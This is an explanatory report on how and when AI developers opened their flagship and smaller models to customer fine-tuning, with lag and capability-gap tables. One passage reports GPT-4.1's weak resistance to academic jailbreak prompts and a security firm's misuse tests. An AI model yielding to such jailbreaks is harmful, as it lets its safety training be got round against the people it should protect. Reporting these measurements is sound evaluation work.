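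The second generation followed in December 2025, and AWS opened less of it. Ordinary customers could tune Nova 2 Lite from the start, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). On SageMaker they could choose full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights instead of adding an adapter. AWS released the more capable Nova 2 Pro only as a preview. As of April 2026, Nova 2 Lite was the only Nova model customers could train with reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. The list from July 2026 includes Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and 2 Lite, but not Premier or 2 Pro.

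Amazon kept its most capable text model closed to fine-tuning in both generations. It opened Pro in the first, when Premier was more capable, and held Pro back in the second. One possible reason for holding back 2 Pro is that it was unfinished, since AWS was still selling it as a preview.

### What Nova Forge opens

On 2 December 2025 AWS launched *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), a service for customers who want to change a model more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning allows. Customers can start from an early checkpoint, a copy of the model that Amazon saved partway through training. AWS gave two reasons for starting early. A finished model is hard to steer towards a specialised field, and it tends to lose general abilities if a customer continues training it on only specialised text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

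Suppose an insurer has millions of old claims files and wants a model that understands them well. Training a finished model on those files alone might teach it the insurer's vocabulary but make it worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Forge lets the insurer take an earlier checkpoint and train it on a mixture, say one part claims files to four parts Amazon's own training data, so the model still trains on general skills while it learns about claims. The insurer can mix in Amazon's data again at each later stage of training.

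Forge customers can also run RFT with a grader in their own environment, which helps if the grader depends on private software. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* describes a safety toolkit that customers can use to align the model with Amazon's guidelines during training and to moderate its answers once it is running. A customer who starts from an early checkpoint probably needs these tools, because developers usually add refusals late in training.

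Forge offers a similar depth of customisation to OpenAI's Custom Models programme. OpenAI selected a few customers and its researchers did the training for them, whereas Forge customers request a subscription through the AWS console and do the training themselves.

Forge clearly offers unusually deep access to a small model, Nova 2 Lite. Amazon told customers that they could start building their own versions with that model, and in August 2026 the setup instructions still directed them to the version of its training software made for it. Forge's name and advertising suggest that it also opens Amazon's best models. AWS described it as a way to "build your own frontier models", and Amazon promised Forge customers early access to Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, which works with several kinds of media. But early access can mean permission to use a model without permission to train it. Some subscribers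 may have been able to train Nova 2 Pro, but the evidence is thin.

In 2026 Amazon cut back much of the Nova range. eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Premier, Nova 2 Omni and the image and video models Canvas and Reel were getting only basic maintenance, while Nova 2 Lite and Forge remained in development. AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists 14 September as Premier's end-of-life date. The cuts affected both tunable and untunable models, since AWS's list of tunable models included Canvas but not Premier. Amazon had also cut jobs related to model customisation and was moving resources to a new frontier model.

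### Amazon releases the weights

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Customers can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware and train it on their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). They can also take a tuned Ergo with them if they leave AWS, which no customer of a closed model can do. AWS also sells help with the training, including ready-made recipes for Ergo written by the scientists behind Forge (AWS, *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI*).

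Ergo appears to be the strongest model that Amazon has released, so Amazon now lets everyone fine-tune its best model. Whether Ergo is below the capability frontier depends on the task. Amazon compared it with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the closed models that it treats as the current generation:

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
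| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private test of tasks from its own businesses | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Ergo is slightly ahead on the first test and far behind on the other two. Amazon reported these figures about its own model, but it had little reason to exaggerate its rivals' lead. On the private test, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Customers can therefore now train a model that Amazon rates above OpenAI's best model of a few months earlier, while OpenAI never opened any model newer than GPT-5.

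Amazon released Ergo this way because customers wanted open weights, which they said gave them control over their AI. Price is also part of the appeal, as Ergo costs a tenth as much as the closed models it trails, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*.

### xAI, Meta and the offers at the end of 2026

It is unclear whether xAI or Meta sells any fine-tuning of its closed flagship. Meta has long released other models with open weights, and AWS's list from July 2026 includes seven of its Llama models. Amazon's comparison includes a newer open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which scored 28.1 on Amazon's private test, less than half Ergo's score. Customers who train it therefore start well below the frontier.

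For the other four developers, the offers at the latest known date were as follows.

| Developer | Flagship | Best model open to tuning | Kind of access | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-4.1; GPT-5 through Microsoft | GPT-4.1 for existing fine-tuning customers only, until 6 January 2027; GPT-5 by invitation | Mid-November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | None known | Closed to new jobs since 10 March 2026 | List of tunable models: 30 July 2026; retirement dates: November 2026 |
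| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.5 Flash | SFT on the cloud platform; RFT through a beta API | August 2026 |
| Amazon | Ergo | Ergo | Open weights, plus a fine-tuning service on SageMaker | Early December 2026 |

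## When have developers opened their best model?

Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google each let customers fine-tune their best model before Amazon did, all within seven weeks in August and September 2024. Google did it again in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI came close with GPT-4.1.

### Seven weeks in 2024

Mistral, a French company, was the first to open its best model to fine-tuning. Mistral AI's *My Tailor is Mistral* (2024) introduced the company's fine-tuning service on 5 June, partly as a way to adapt smaller models to specialised fields. On 7 August, Mistral AI's *Build, tweak, repeat* (2024) extended the service to all the company's flagship and specialist models, including its best model, Mistral Large 2, which was two weeks old.

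Mistral said it offered fine-tuning for Large 2 because customers kept finding more specialised uses for language models, so developers had to be able to tailor "frontier models" quickly. It mentioned neither safety nor price. Withholding fine-tuning for Large 2 would have done little for safety, because Mistral had already published the weights for research and other non-commercial use. Anyone with enough hardware could already fine-tune the model, and the service made this practical for businesses.

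OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on 20 August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), this was one of the features developers had requested most. Customers on every paid tier could start that day, whereas the year before, OpenAI had required them to apply for access to GPT-4 fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o cost $25 per million training tokens. The shop with the support tickets would have paid $4.50 to train it on 400 of them, at 150 tokens each and with three passes. Until 23 September it would have paid nothing, because OpenAI gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day. Running the tuned model cost $3.75 per million input tokens, one and a half times the $2.50 that OpenAI's model page *GPT-4.1* lists for ordinary GPT-4o. A year earlier, tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had cost eight times as much to run as the ordinary version.

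OpenAI published two results from partners who tested the service early. Cosine tuned GPT-4o on examples of software engineers at work, and its coding assistant Genie then solved 43.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. That was the highest score at the time, although the test was only a week old. Eight months later GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 per cent without any tuning. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but Cosine's lead over untuned models evidently didn't last long.

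The other partner, Distyl, took first place on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. Its tuned GPT-4o got 71.83 per cent right. The runner-up got 70.37 per cent with a system built on Granite-34b-code, a much smaller open-weight model from IBM. Tuning a flagship model brought only a slight advantage, at least on this task.

OpenAI said it continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It gave no test results and did not explain why it could now open GPT-4o fine-tuning to everyone when it had never done so with GPT-4.

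GPT-4o was OpenAI's flagship at that point. Its closest rival was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June but not opened to fine-tuning. Ordinary customers could therefore fine-tune a model at or very near the capability frontier. This lasted 23 days, until OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September, while the free training offer was still running.

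Google also opened its best model to tuning on 24 September, when it made tuning of Gemini 1.5 Pro generally available to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* show that customers could tune the new "002" version on the day it came out, using text, images, audio or documents. Tuning of the older Gemini 1.0 was still in preview, so Google had finished the service for its best model first, the reverse of the usual order. It recommended tuning for specialised fields whose language differs a lot from the model's original training data.

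### GPT-4.1 and the models above it

GPT-4.1 is a weaker exception. OpenAI released it on 14 April 2025, and Microsoft promised in *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers* to offer supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini later that week. Customers could soon fine-tune it on OpenAI's own platform too. One customer reported in the forum thread *Model gpt-4.1 is not available for fine-tuning or does not exist* that entering the model's full, dated name solved the problem.

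Even before o3 followed two days later, GPT-4.1 was not clearly OpenAI's best model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compares it with three models that were already on sale. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 54.6 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
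| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| OpenAI's own test of hard instructions | 49.1 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4.1 led on software engineering, but the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were far ahead in mathematics. Among OpenAI's models that answer without a reasoning step, GPT-4.1 was the best for only some tasks, since GPT-4.5 did better than it on science questions and on following instructions.

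OpenAI is not known to have opened GPT-4.5 to fine-tuning. It released the model as a research preview and described it as large and compute-intensive. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 on 14 July because the new model performed similarly or better on many tasks at much lower cost.

AIN's *OpenAI has introduced a new set of GPT-4.1 models* (2025) described the GPT-4.1 release as a response to Google and Anthropic, which had both just released strong programming models. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could also take in a million tokens at once.

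CyberScoop noted that OpenAI published no safety report with GPT-4.1. SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, found in its own tests that the model was three times as likely as its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI had a commercial interest in finding problems.

eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports OpenAI's own scores, published in mid-May, for how well GPT-4.1 resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 against a set from academic research, worse than o3 or GPT-4o mini. If Microsoft kept to its timetable, customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 about four weeks before OpenAI published these scores.

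### Gemini 2.5 Pro with its reasoning left out

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to supervised fine-tuning on 8 August 2025, along with the small Flash-Lite. When it made the 2.5 models generally available on 17 June, it had offered fine-tuning only for Flash. Google did not release Gemini 3 Pro until November, so its cloud customers could tune its best model for more than three months. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, so 2.5 Pro was probably already a little below the frontier when Google opened it.

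Developers could not fine-tune models through Google's simpler Gemini API. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* said the company planned to bring fine-tuning back to that API but gave no date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most informative of the exceptions because it is a reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of the desired output, but a reasoning model's output includes long intermediate work that the customer doesn't have. One participant in the OpenAI forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini* explained that OpenAI doesn't let customers train its reasoning models on reasoning that the customers wrote, and doesn't show them what form its models' reasoning takes. Reinforcement fine-tuning avoids the problem because the model writes the reasoning and a grader scores the answer.

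Google's approach was simpler. Customers supplied only questions and answers, without reasoning, and the tuned model learned to answer directly. Google Cloud advised them to turn the model's reasoning off after tuning, or down to its lowest setting, which could improve results on the tuned task and lower the cost.

This would suit the shop well, since sorting a ticket takes little reasoning. It would suit an accountant much less if she wanted a model for difficult tax questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength on hard problems came largely from working through them step by step, and she would be training it to skip those steps. Google let customers tune its flagship model, but those who followed its advice gave up part of the model's reasoning ability.

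Google also put slightly tighter limits on Pro than on its smaller models. It capped the adapter size at 8 for 2.5 Pro and 16 for 2.5 Flash, so Pro customers had fewer added weights to train. When Google introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* listed Flash and Flash-Lite but not Pro. Microsoft, by contrast, added DPO for the full-sized GPT-4.1 as well as for mini and opened training in 12 more regions, according to Windows Report's *Azure AI just made GPT-4.1 fine-tuning faster and more accessible*.

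### Developers that publish their weights

A company that publishes the weights of its flagship model can't withhold fine-tuning, although its licence may limit what people do with the fine-tuned model. DeepSeek, Alibaba (with Qwen) and Z.ai (with GLM) have all published the weights of leading models, as Meta did with Llama. OpenAI and Google also publish weights, for gpt-oss and Gemma, but these models are weaker than their flagships.

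Customers who don't want to run their own hardware can pay another company to host the training. In 2026 Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, opened a public preview of Cortex Training, which tunes open-weight models including Qwen, DeepSeek, Nvidia's Nemotron and Gemma. Customers can train an adapter or all of the weights, using supervised or reinforcement training. They can also write their own training procedure, which neither OpenAI nor Google allows on its closed models. One early customer, ResolveAI, described jobs that run on hundreds of processors and sometimes more than a thousand.

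Snowflake calls open-weight models "increasingly competitive with frontier models" but does not call them equal. As with Amazon's Ergo, the gap with frontier models is small on some tasks and wide on others. A customer who tunes a leading open-weight model gets much more control over the training but starts from a weaker model for some tasks.

### What the opened models had in common

Competition may explain why developers opened their best models to fine-tuning in 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, reached Google's cloud on 23 July, two weeks before Mistral's announcement. It gave customers who couldn't tune a closed flagship a strong alternative. But no developer gave competition as its reason, and competition can't be enough on its own, because it was at least as fierce in 2026, when OpenAI was closing its fine-tuning service.

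Whether a developer leads or trails its rivals may matter more. Mistral in 2024 and Amazon in 2026 both trailed, and a trailing company has more to gain by offering something its rivals won't. This doesn't explain OpenAI's decision to open GPT-4o to fine-tuning, since OpenAI was at or near the front at the time.

The models that developers opened for fine-tuning also tend to have moderate prices. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.1 or the models released with it, so price is the best available guide to size. OpenAI opened GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cost $2.50 and $2.00 per million input tokens, and withdrew the costly GPT-4.5 without opening it. A low price did not guarantee fine-tuning, since OpenAI never offered it for the reasoning model o3-mini, which cost only $1.10.

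Hidden reasoning better distinguishes the models that developers have opened to fine-tuning from those they have restricted. Customers could tune Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which all answer without hidden reasoning, and Google left the hidden reasoning out when customers tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, the first OpenAI reasoning model that customers could tune was the small o4-mini. OpenAI opened the larger GPT-5 only by invitation. No developer is known to have let ordinary customers train the hidden reasoning of a closed flagship model.

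OpenAI's published risk ratings do little to explain which models it opened for fine-tuning. Its *o3 and o4-mini system card* puts both models below the company's "High" threshold, yet OpenAI opened only o4-mini. Its *GPT-4.5 system card* reports no significant increase in risk over the company's existing models, but OpenAI didn't open GPT-4.5 either.

### How the exceptions ended

All five models stayed open to fine-tuning after their developers had released better ones.

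| Model | Opened | Developer's next flagship | End of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 7 August 2024 | Mistral Large 24.11, November 2024 | Mistral no longer actively supports its fine-tuning service |
| GPT-4o | 20 August 2024 | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | OpenAI switches off tuned versions on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | Google ended access to the model by 24 September 2025 |
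| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | OpenAI switches off tuned versions on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google set the model's retirement for 16 October 2026 |

Once developers had opened a model to fine-tuning, they usually kept it open until retirement, but they stopped opening each new flagship. Mistral continued for one more generation. By May 2025, Mistral AI's *Text Fine-tuning* listed Mistral Large 24.11 among the tunable models. Savage (2025) reports in *Fine Tune Mistral Models on Azure AI Foundry* that Microsoft had already opened the same model on Azure that February, making Azure the second platform, after Mistral's own, to offer fine-tuning of Mistral's models.

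Mistral later deprecated its whole fine-tuning service. The last list of tunable models, in Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*, includes the latest Mistral Large but no Mistral Medium, although Mistral released new closed models under that name in 2025. Mistral had therefore begun to withhold some of its strongest closed models from fine-tuning before it deprecated the service.

On 2 April 2026 Google moved Gemini 2.5 Pro's retirement from June to 16 October, which gave the customer with a production service on a tuned version more time. In a second thread, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a customer in the same position asked whether tuned versions would also stop on the new date, and whether Google planned to open Gemini 3.1 Pro to fine-tuning. The tuned versions will almost certainly stop then, because they are adapters that run on the base model. Google's August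 list of models for reinforcement fine-tuning still did not include 3.1 Pro.

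## How far does fine-tuning trail a model's release?

When developers opened a model to fine-tuning, they did so between the day of its release and about eight months later. They never opened most of their best models, so this range covers only part of the delay.

The table covers the models for which both dates are known at least roughly. It leaves out Amazon's Nova models because it is less clear when fine-tuning opened for them.

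| Model | Released | Opened to fine-tuning | Kind of access | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 March 2023 | 22 August 2023 | General | 174 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 6 November 2023 | On application | 237 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 10 July 2024 | Preview, on request | 119 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13 March 2024 | 1 November 2024 | General, one region | 233 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 20 August 2024 | General | 99 |
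| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 | General | 133 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | General by 20 August | 5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 7 August 2024 | General | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 8 August 2025 | General | 136 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 | General | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | General | 23 |
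| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | Verified organisations, RFT only | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 April 2025 | By 17 June 2025 | General | At most 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17 June 2025 | 8 August 2025 | General | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 October 2025 | Private beta, RFT only | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Between June and August 2026 | Beta API | 90 to 181 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | By the end of July 2026 | General | At most 73 |

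Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), which starts in October 2023. The date fine-tuning opened for GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). That model's release date is inferred from the name of the oldest version in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. The release dates for GPT-4 and the Google and Mistral models come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For Claude 3 Haiku, the table uses AWS's launch date. Epoch AI's date is six days earlier, which would make both of the model's lags six days longer.

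### When the clock starts

The lag also depends on which release counts, because developers often update a model under the same name and customers usually tune the newest version. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, the model had been on sale for 99 days, but the version customers tuned was 14 days old. Google opened a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to fine-tuning on the day that version came out, so the lag is 133 days counting from the model's release and zero counting from the version's.

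Previews cause a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lag falls from 136 days to 52 when measured from the date Google made the model generally available. GPT-4's lag falls from 237 days to about four months when measured from July 2023, when every developer could use the model.

The table measures the delay from a model's first release, because that is when a customer who wanted to tune the model began to wait. Measuring from the later dates instead shows how old the weights were when customers could first train them. By that measure, developers look much faster. In 2024, both OpenAI and Google opened fine-tuning on weights that were at most two weeks old.

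### Small models and flagships

Developers mostly opened fine-tuning sooner after release for their small models than for their larger ones. OpenAI took five days for GPT-4o mini and 99 for GPT-4o. Its four small models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini) averaged 12 days. Google opened fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Flash within 61 days of release and for Gemini 2.5 Pro after 136.

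There are two clear exceptions. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for the full-sized GPT-4.1 on the day the model came out, and for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano 23 days later. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family, yet fine-tuning for it took longer to reach ordinary customers than for any other model in the table. Size can't be the only cause of the lag, and the developer probably matters at least as much.

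Some of the difference between small models and flagships also comes from the order of release. GPT-4o mini came out two months after GPT-4o, but OpenAI opened the two to fine-tuning only four weeks apart. Counting from GPT-4o's release in May 2024, customers waited 71 days to fine-tune GPT-4o mini and 99 days to fine-tune GPT-4o.

### Why the average misleads

OpenAI opened fine-tuning to ordinary customers for seven models in the table, if o4-mini counts. The lags were 174, 99, 5, 0, 0, 23 and 21 days, an average of 46. That average is a very poor guide to how long a customer would wait to tune a new OpenAI model.

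The average leaves out every model that OpenAI never opened to fine-tuning, because such a model has no opening date. A hospital would make the same mistake if it measured waiting times only among patients it had already treated. Statisticians call the missing waits "censored", meaning that they are known only to have lasted at least until a certain day.

For four of OpenAI's unopened models, the minimum waits are:

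- **o3:** 386 days, from its release until OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026
- **GPT-5:** 273 days until the same date, for customers outside the private beta
- **GPT-4.5:** 137 days, from its release until OpenAI withdrew the model
- **GPT-5.5:** 13 days, from its arrival in the API until the closure

If OpenAI had opened each of these on the last day of its minimum wait, the average over all eleven models would be 103 days, more than twice as long. Even that is too short, because OpenAI didn't open them then either. GPT-5.5 lowers the average because the closure came so soon after its release.

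Counting the models that customers could fine-tune works better than averaging the delay in days, because most models never opened to fine-tuning. From GPT-4o's release in May 2024 until the closure, OpenAI added 21 general-purpose text models to its API, not counting specialised variants such as the Pro and coding models. Ordinary customers could fine-tune six of them, so the median wait has no finite length.

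The count also gives a fairer comparison by size. OpenAI opened fine-tuning for four of the ten small models and two of the eleven larger ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These numbers are small, but they fit the general pattern that OpenAI was more likely to open fine-tuning for small models.

OpenAI's mean lag was 174 days for the model it opened to fine-tuning in 2023, 52 for the two in 2024 and 11 for the four in 2025. This trend is misleading because it suggests that OpenAI was getting faster at opening its models, when it opened no model released after April 2025 to ordinary customers and began closing the service a year later.

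Anthropic's average of 233 days comes from a single model, Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic's Opus models don't affect the figure, although customers would most want to ask about those. When AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on Haiku, Claude Opus 4 had been out for 292 days, and ordinary customers had never been able to fine-tune it.

### Twenty-three days of GPT-4o

A delay in offering fine-tuning matters more when the developer's next flagship comes soon. GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model for 122 days, from 13 May 2024 until o1-preview arrived on 12 September. Ordinary customers could fine-tune it from day 99, so they could tune the best model OpenAI sold for only 23 days, about a fifth of that period.

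If OpenAI had opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o as quickly as it did for GPT-4o mini, customers would have had access to it for 117 of the 122 days between the releases of GPT-4o and o1-preview. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's lag, fine-tuning would have opened 52 days after o1-preview came out, so customers would have had no access during that period.

The result changes a great deal if only non-reasoning models count. There is a case for this, since o1-preview was a new kind of model rather than a simple replacement for GPT-4o. It also lacked some basic features that developers relied on, including system messages, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. By this count, GPT-4o's successor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. Customers could tune OpenAI's best non-reasoning model for 191 of the 290 days between the two releases, or about two thirds of that period.

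The next gap lasted only until GPT-4.1 came out, 46 days after GPT-4.5. Customers could fine-tune GPT-4.1 immediately, and Epoch AI rates the two models as practically equal in general ability, at 137.5 and 137.6 on its index. So from August 2024 until GPT-5 came out a year later, OpenAI's customers could nearly always fine-tune its best non-reasoning model or one about as good.

Google opened the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to fine-tuning on the day it came out, when it was the strongest non-reasoning model from any developer on the same index. Anthropic overtook it 28 days later with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

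But the non-reasoning models were becoming less valuable to tune. After the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. A customer who could always tune the best non-reasoning model would still have kept falling further behind the frontier.

### The gap in capability

The delay in days is a poor measure of what customers missed, because some new models improve on the old ones much more than others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many standard tests into a single score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

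On the scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, the gap between the best OpenAI model that ordinary customers could tune and the best one on sale went up and down:

| Date | Best tunable model | Best model on sale | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | GPT-4o, 129.1 | GPT-4o, 129.1 | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | GPT-4o, 129.1 | o1, 142.7 | 13.6 |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1, 137.5 | o1, 142.7 | 5.2 |
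| 7 May 2025 | o4-mini, 146.5 | o3, 147.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 August 2025 | o4-mini, 146.5 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 May 2026 | o4-mini, 146.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 14.8 |

o4-mini was a small model, but when OpenAI opened it to fine-tuning, it scored almost the same as o3, well within the margin of error. It fell far below the frontier over the following year, as OpenAI released several stronger models and opened none of them to fine-tuning by ordinary customers.

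The gap of about 15 points was also not much larger than earlier ones. It was nearly as large in December 2024, and GPT-4 was about 13 points ahead when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. Each point also represented more time in 2023, because the frontier was moving more slowly. Epoch AI finds that progress on the index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. OpenAI eventually closed the earlier gaps by opening a better model to fine-tuning, but it never closed the last one.

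At 14 to 15 points a year, 14.8 points is about a year of progress. The release dates show a similar lag. OpenAI's o3, the first model to score above o4-mini, had been out for almost 13 months when OpenAI announced the closure.

That figure applies only to customers who could use reinforcement fine-tuning. For a company that wanted to train a model on 500 labelled tickets with supervised fine-tuning, the best available model was GPT-4.1, which was 23.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 20 months of progress at 14 points a year. Since OpenAI ended o4-mini fine-tuning in October 2026, GPT-4.1 has been the best model left for existing customers too. Customers whom OpenAI or Microsoft had invited to tune GPT-5 were 11.3 points behind, or roughly ten months.

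The gap at other developers was very different. When AWS stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs on Claude 3 Haiku in March 2026, it was the only Claude model that ordinary customers could tune. It scores only 117.5, well below the first GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 154.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1. Customers therefore lost little general ability, at least by this measure, when Google withheld the Pro model from fine-tuning in the summer of 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also only about six points behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

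### How far to trust the index

These gaps are estimates. Epoch's plausible scores range from 143.4 to 153.2 for o4-mini and from 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The ranges don't overlap, so o4-mini was almost certainly behind, but the gap could be several points larger or smaller. Epoch also recalculates the scores as new test results come in. In three of its 2026 tables, the gap was 12.4, 14.8 and 15.3 points, or 11 to 13 months at 14 points a year.

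The choice of flagship matters about as much. GPT-5.5 Pro uses extra computing power for hard problems, and many customers would never pay for it. o4-mini was 12.1 points, or about ten months, behind the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.6.

A bigger limitation is that the index measures general ability before any tuning, so it can't show how often a tuned o4-mini would beat GPT-5.5 at one narrow job. It is better evidence of the general ability of the models customers started with than of how good their tuned models were.

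### Open-weight models on the same scale

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the strongest open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no model was clearly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the scores. This rule is generous, and the lag would be six months if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher.

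The stricter figure is the fairer comparison with o4-mini's one-year lag, because both estimates compare scores directly. By that measure, OpenAI's best tunable model was about twice as far behind as the best open-weight models. The ratio is similar when the gap is measured in points, at 14.8 for o4-mini and an average of 8 for open-weight models.

Epoch gives two reasons why the open-weight lag may be longer than it appears. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes don't release their most capable models. The second reason also applies to o4-mini, which presumably trailed OpenAI's best unreleased model by more than it trailed GPT-5.5 Pro.

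Even so, open-weight models had overtaken o4-mini before OpenAI announced the closure. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched it in December 2025, at 146.6, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, at 148.4. By 7 May the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.4. Customers who could arrange the training could therefore tune a more capable model outside OpenAI during the last few months in which its service accepted new customers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had offered a similar alternative before OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024. Its score of 129.0 was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

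## What technical and commercial reasons favour smaller and older models?

Developers have explained their choice of tunable models mainly by how much tuning helps customers. When OpenAI limited GPT-4 fine-tuning to applicants in November 2023, it said the model took more work to improve than GPT-3.5. Anthropic and Amazon presented tuned Claude 3 Haiku as a fast, cheap substitute for larger Claude models. By May 2026 OpenAI was telling customers that they rarely needed fine-tuning. These explanations omit what tuning costs the developer, which may explain more of the choice.

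### Less for tuning to fix

OpenAI gave its latest reason in the email announcing the closure of self-serve fine-tuning. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

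Like OpenAI's 2023 remark about GPT-4, the email says that a better base model leaves less for tuning to fix. If an untuned model sorts 70 per cent of the shop's tickets correctly, tuning can add up to 30 percentage points, but only up to eight if the model already sorts 92 per cent correctly. The email also fits how customers had used tuning. Early users of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning mostly wanted to change the form of the answer, which newer models can usually do from a written instruction.

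The argument is weaker when the model's mistakes come from missing information. The shop sends complaints about cancelled orders to refunds for reasons nobody wrote down, and neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-5.5 has that information. A stronger model is better at picking up the habit from a dozen examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning helps it less, but may still help.

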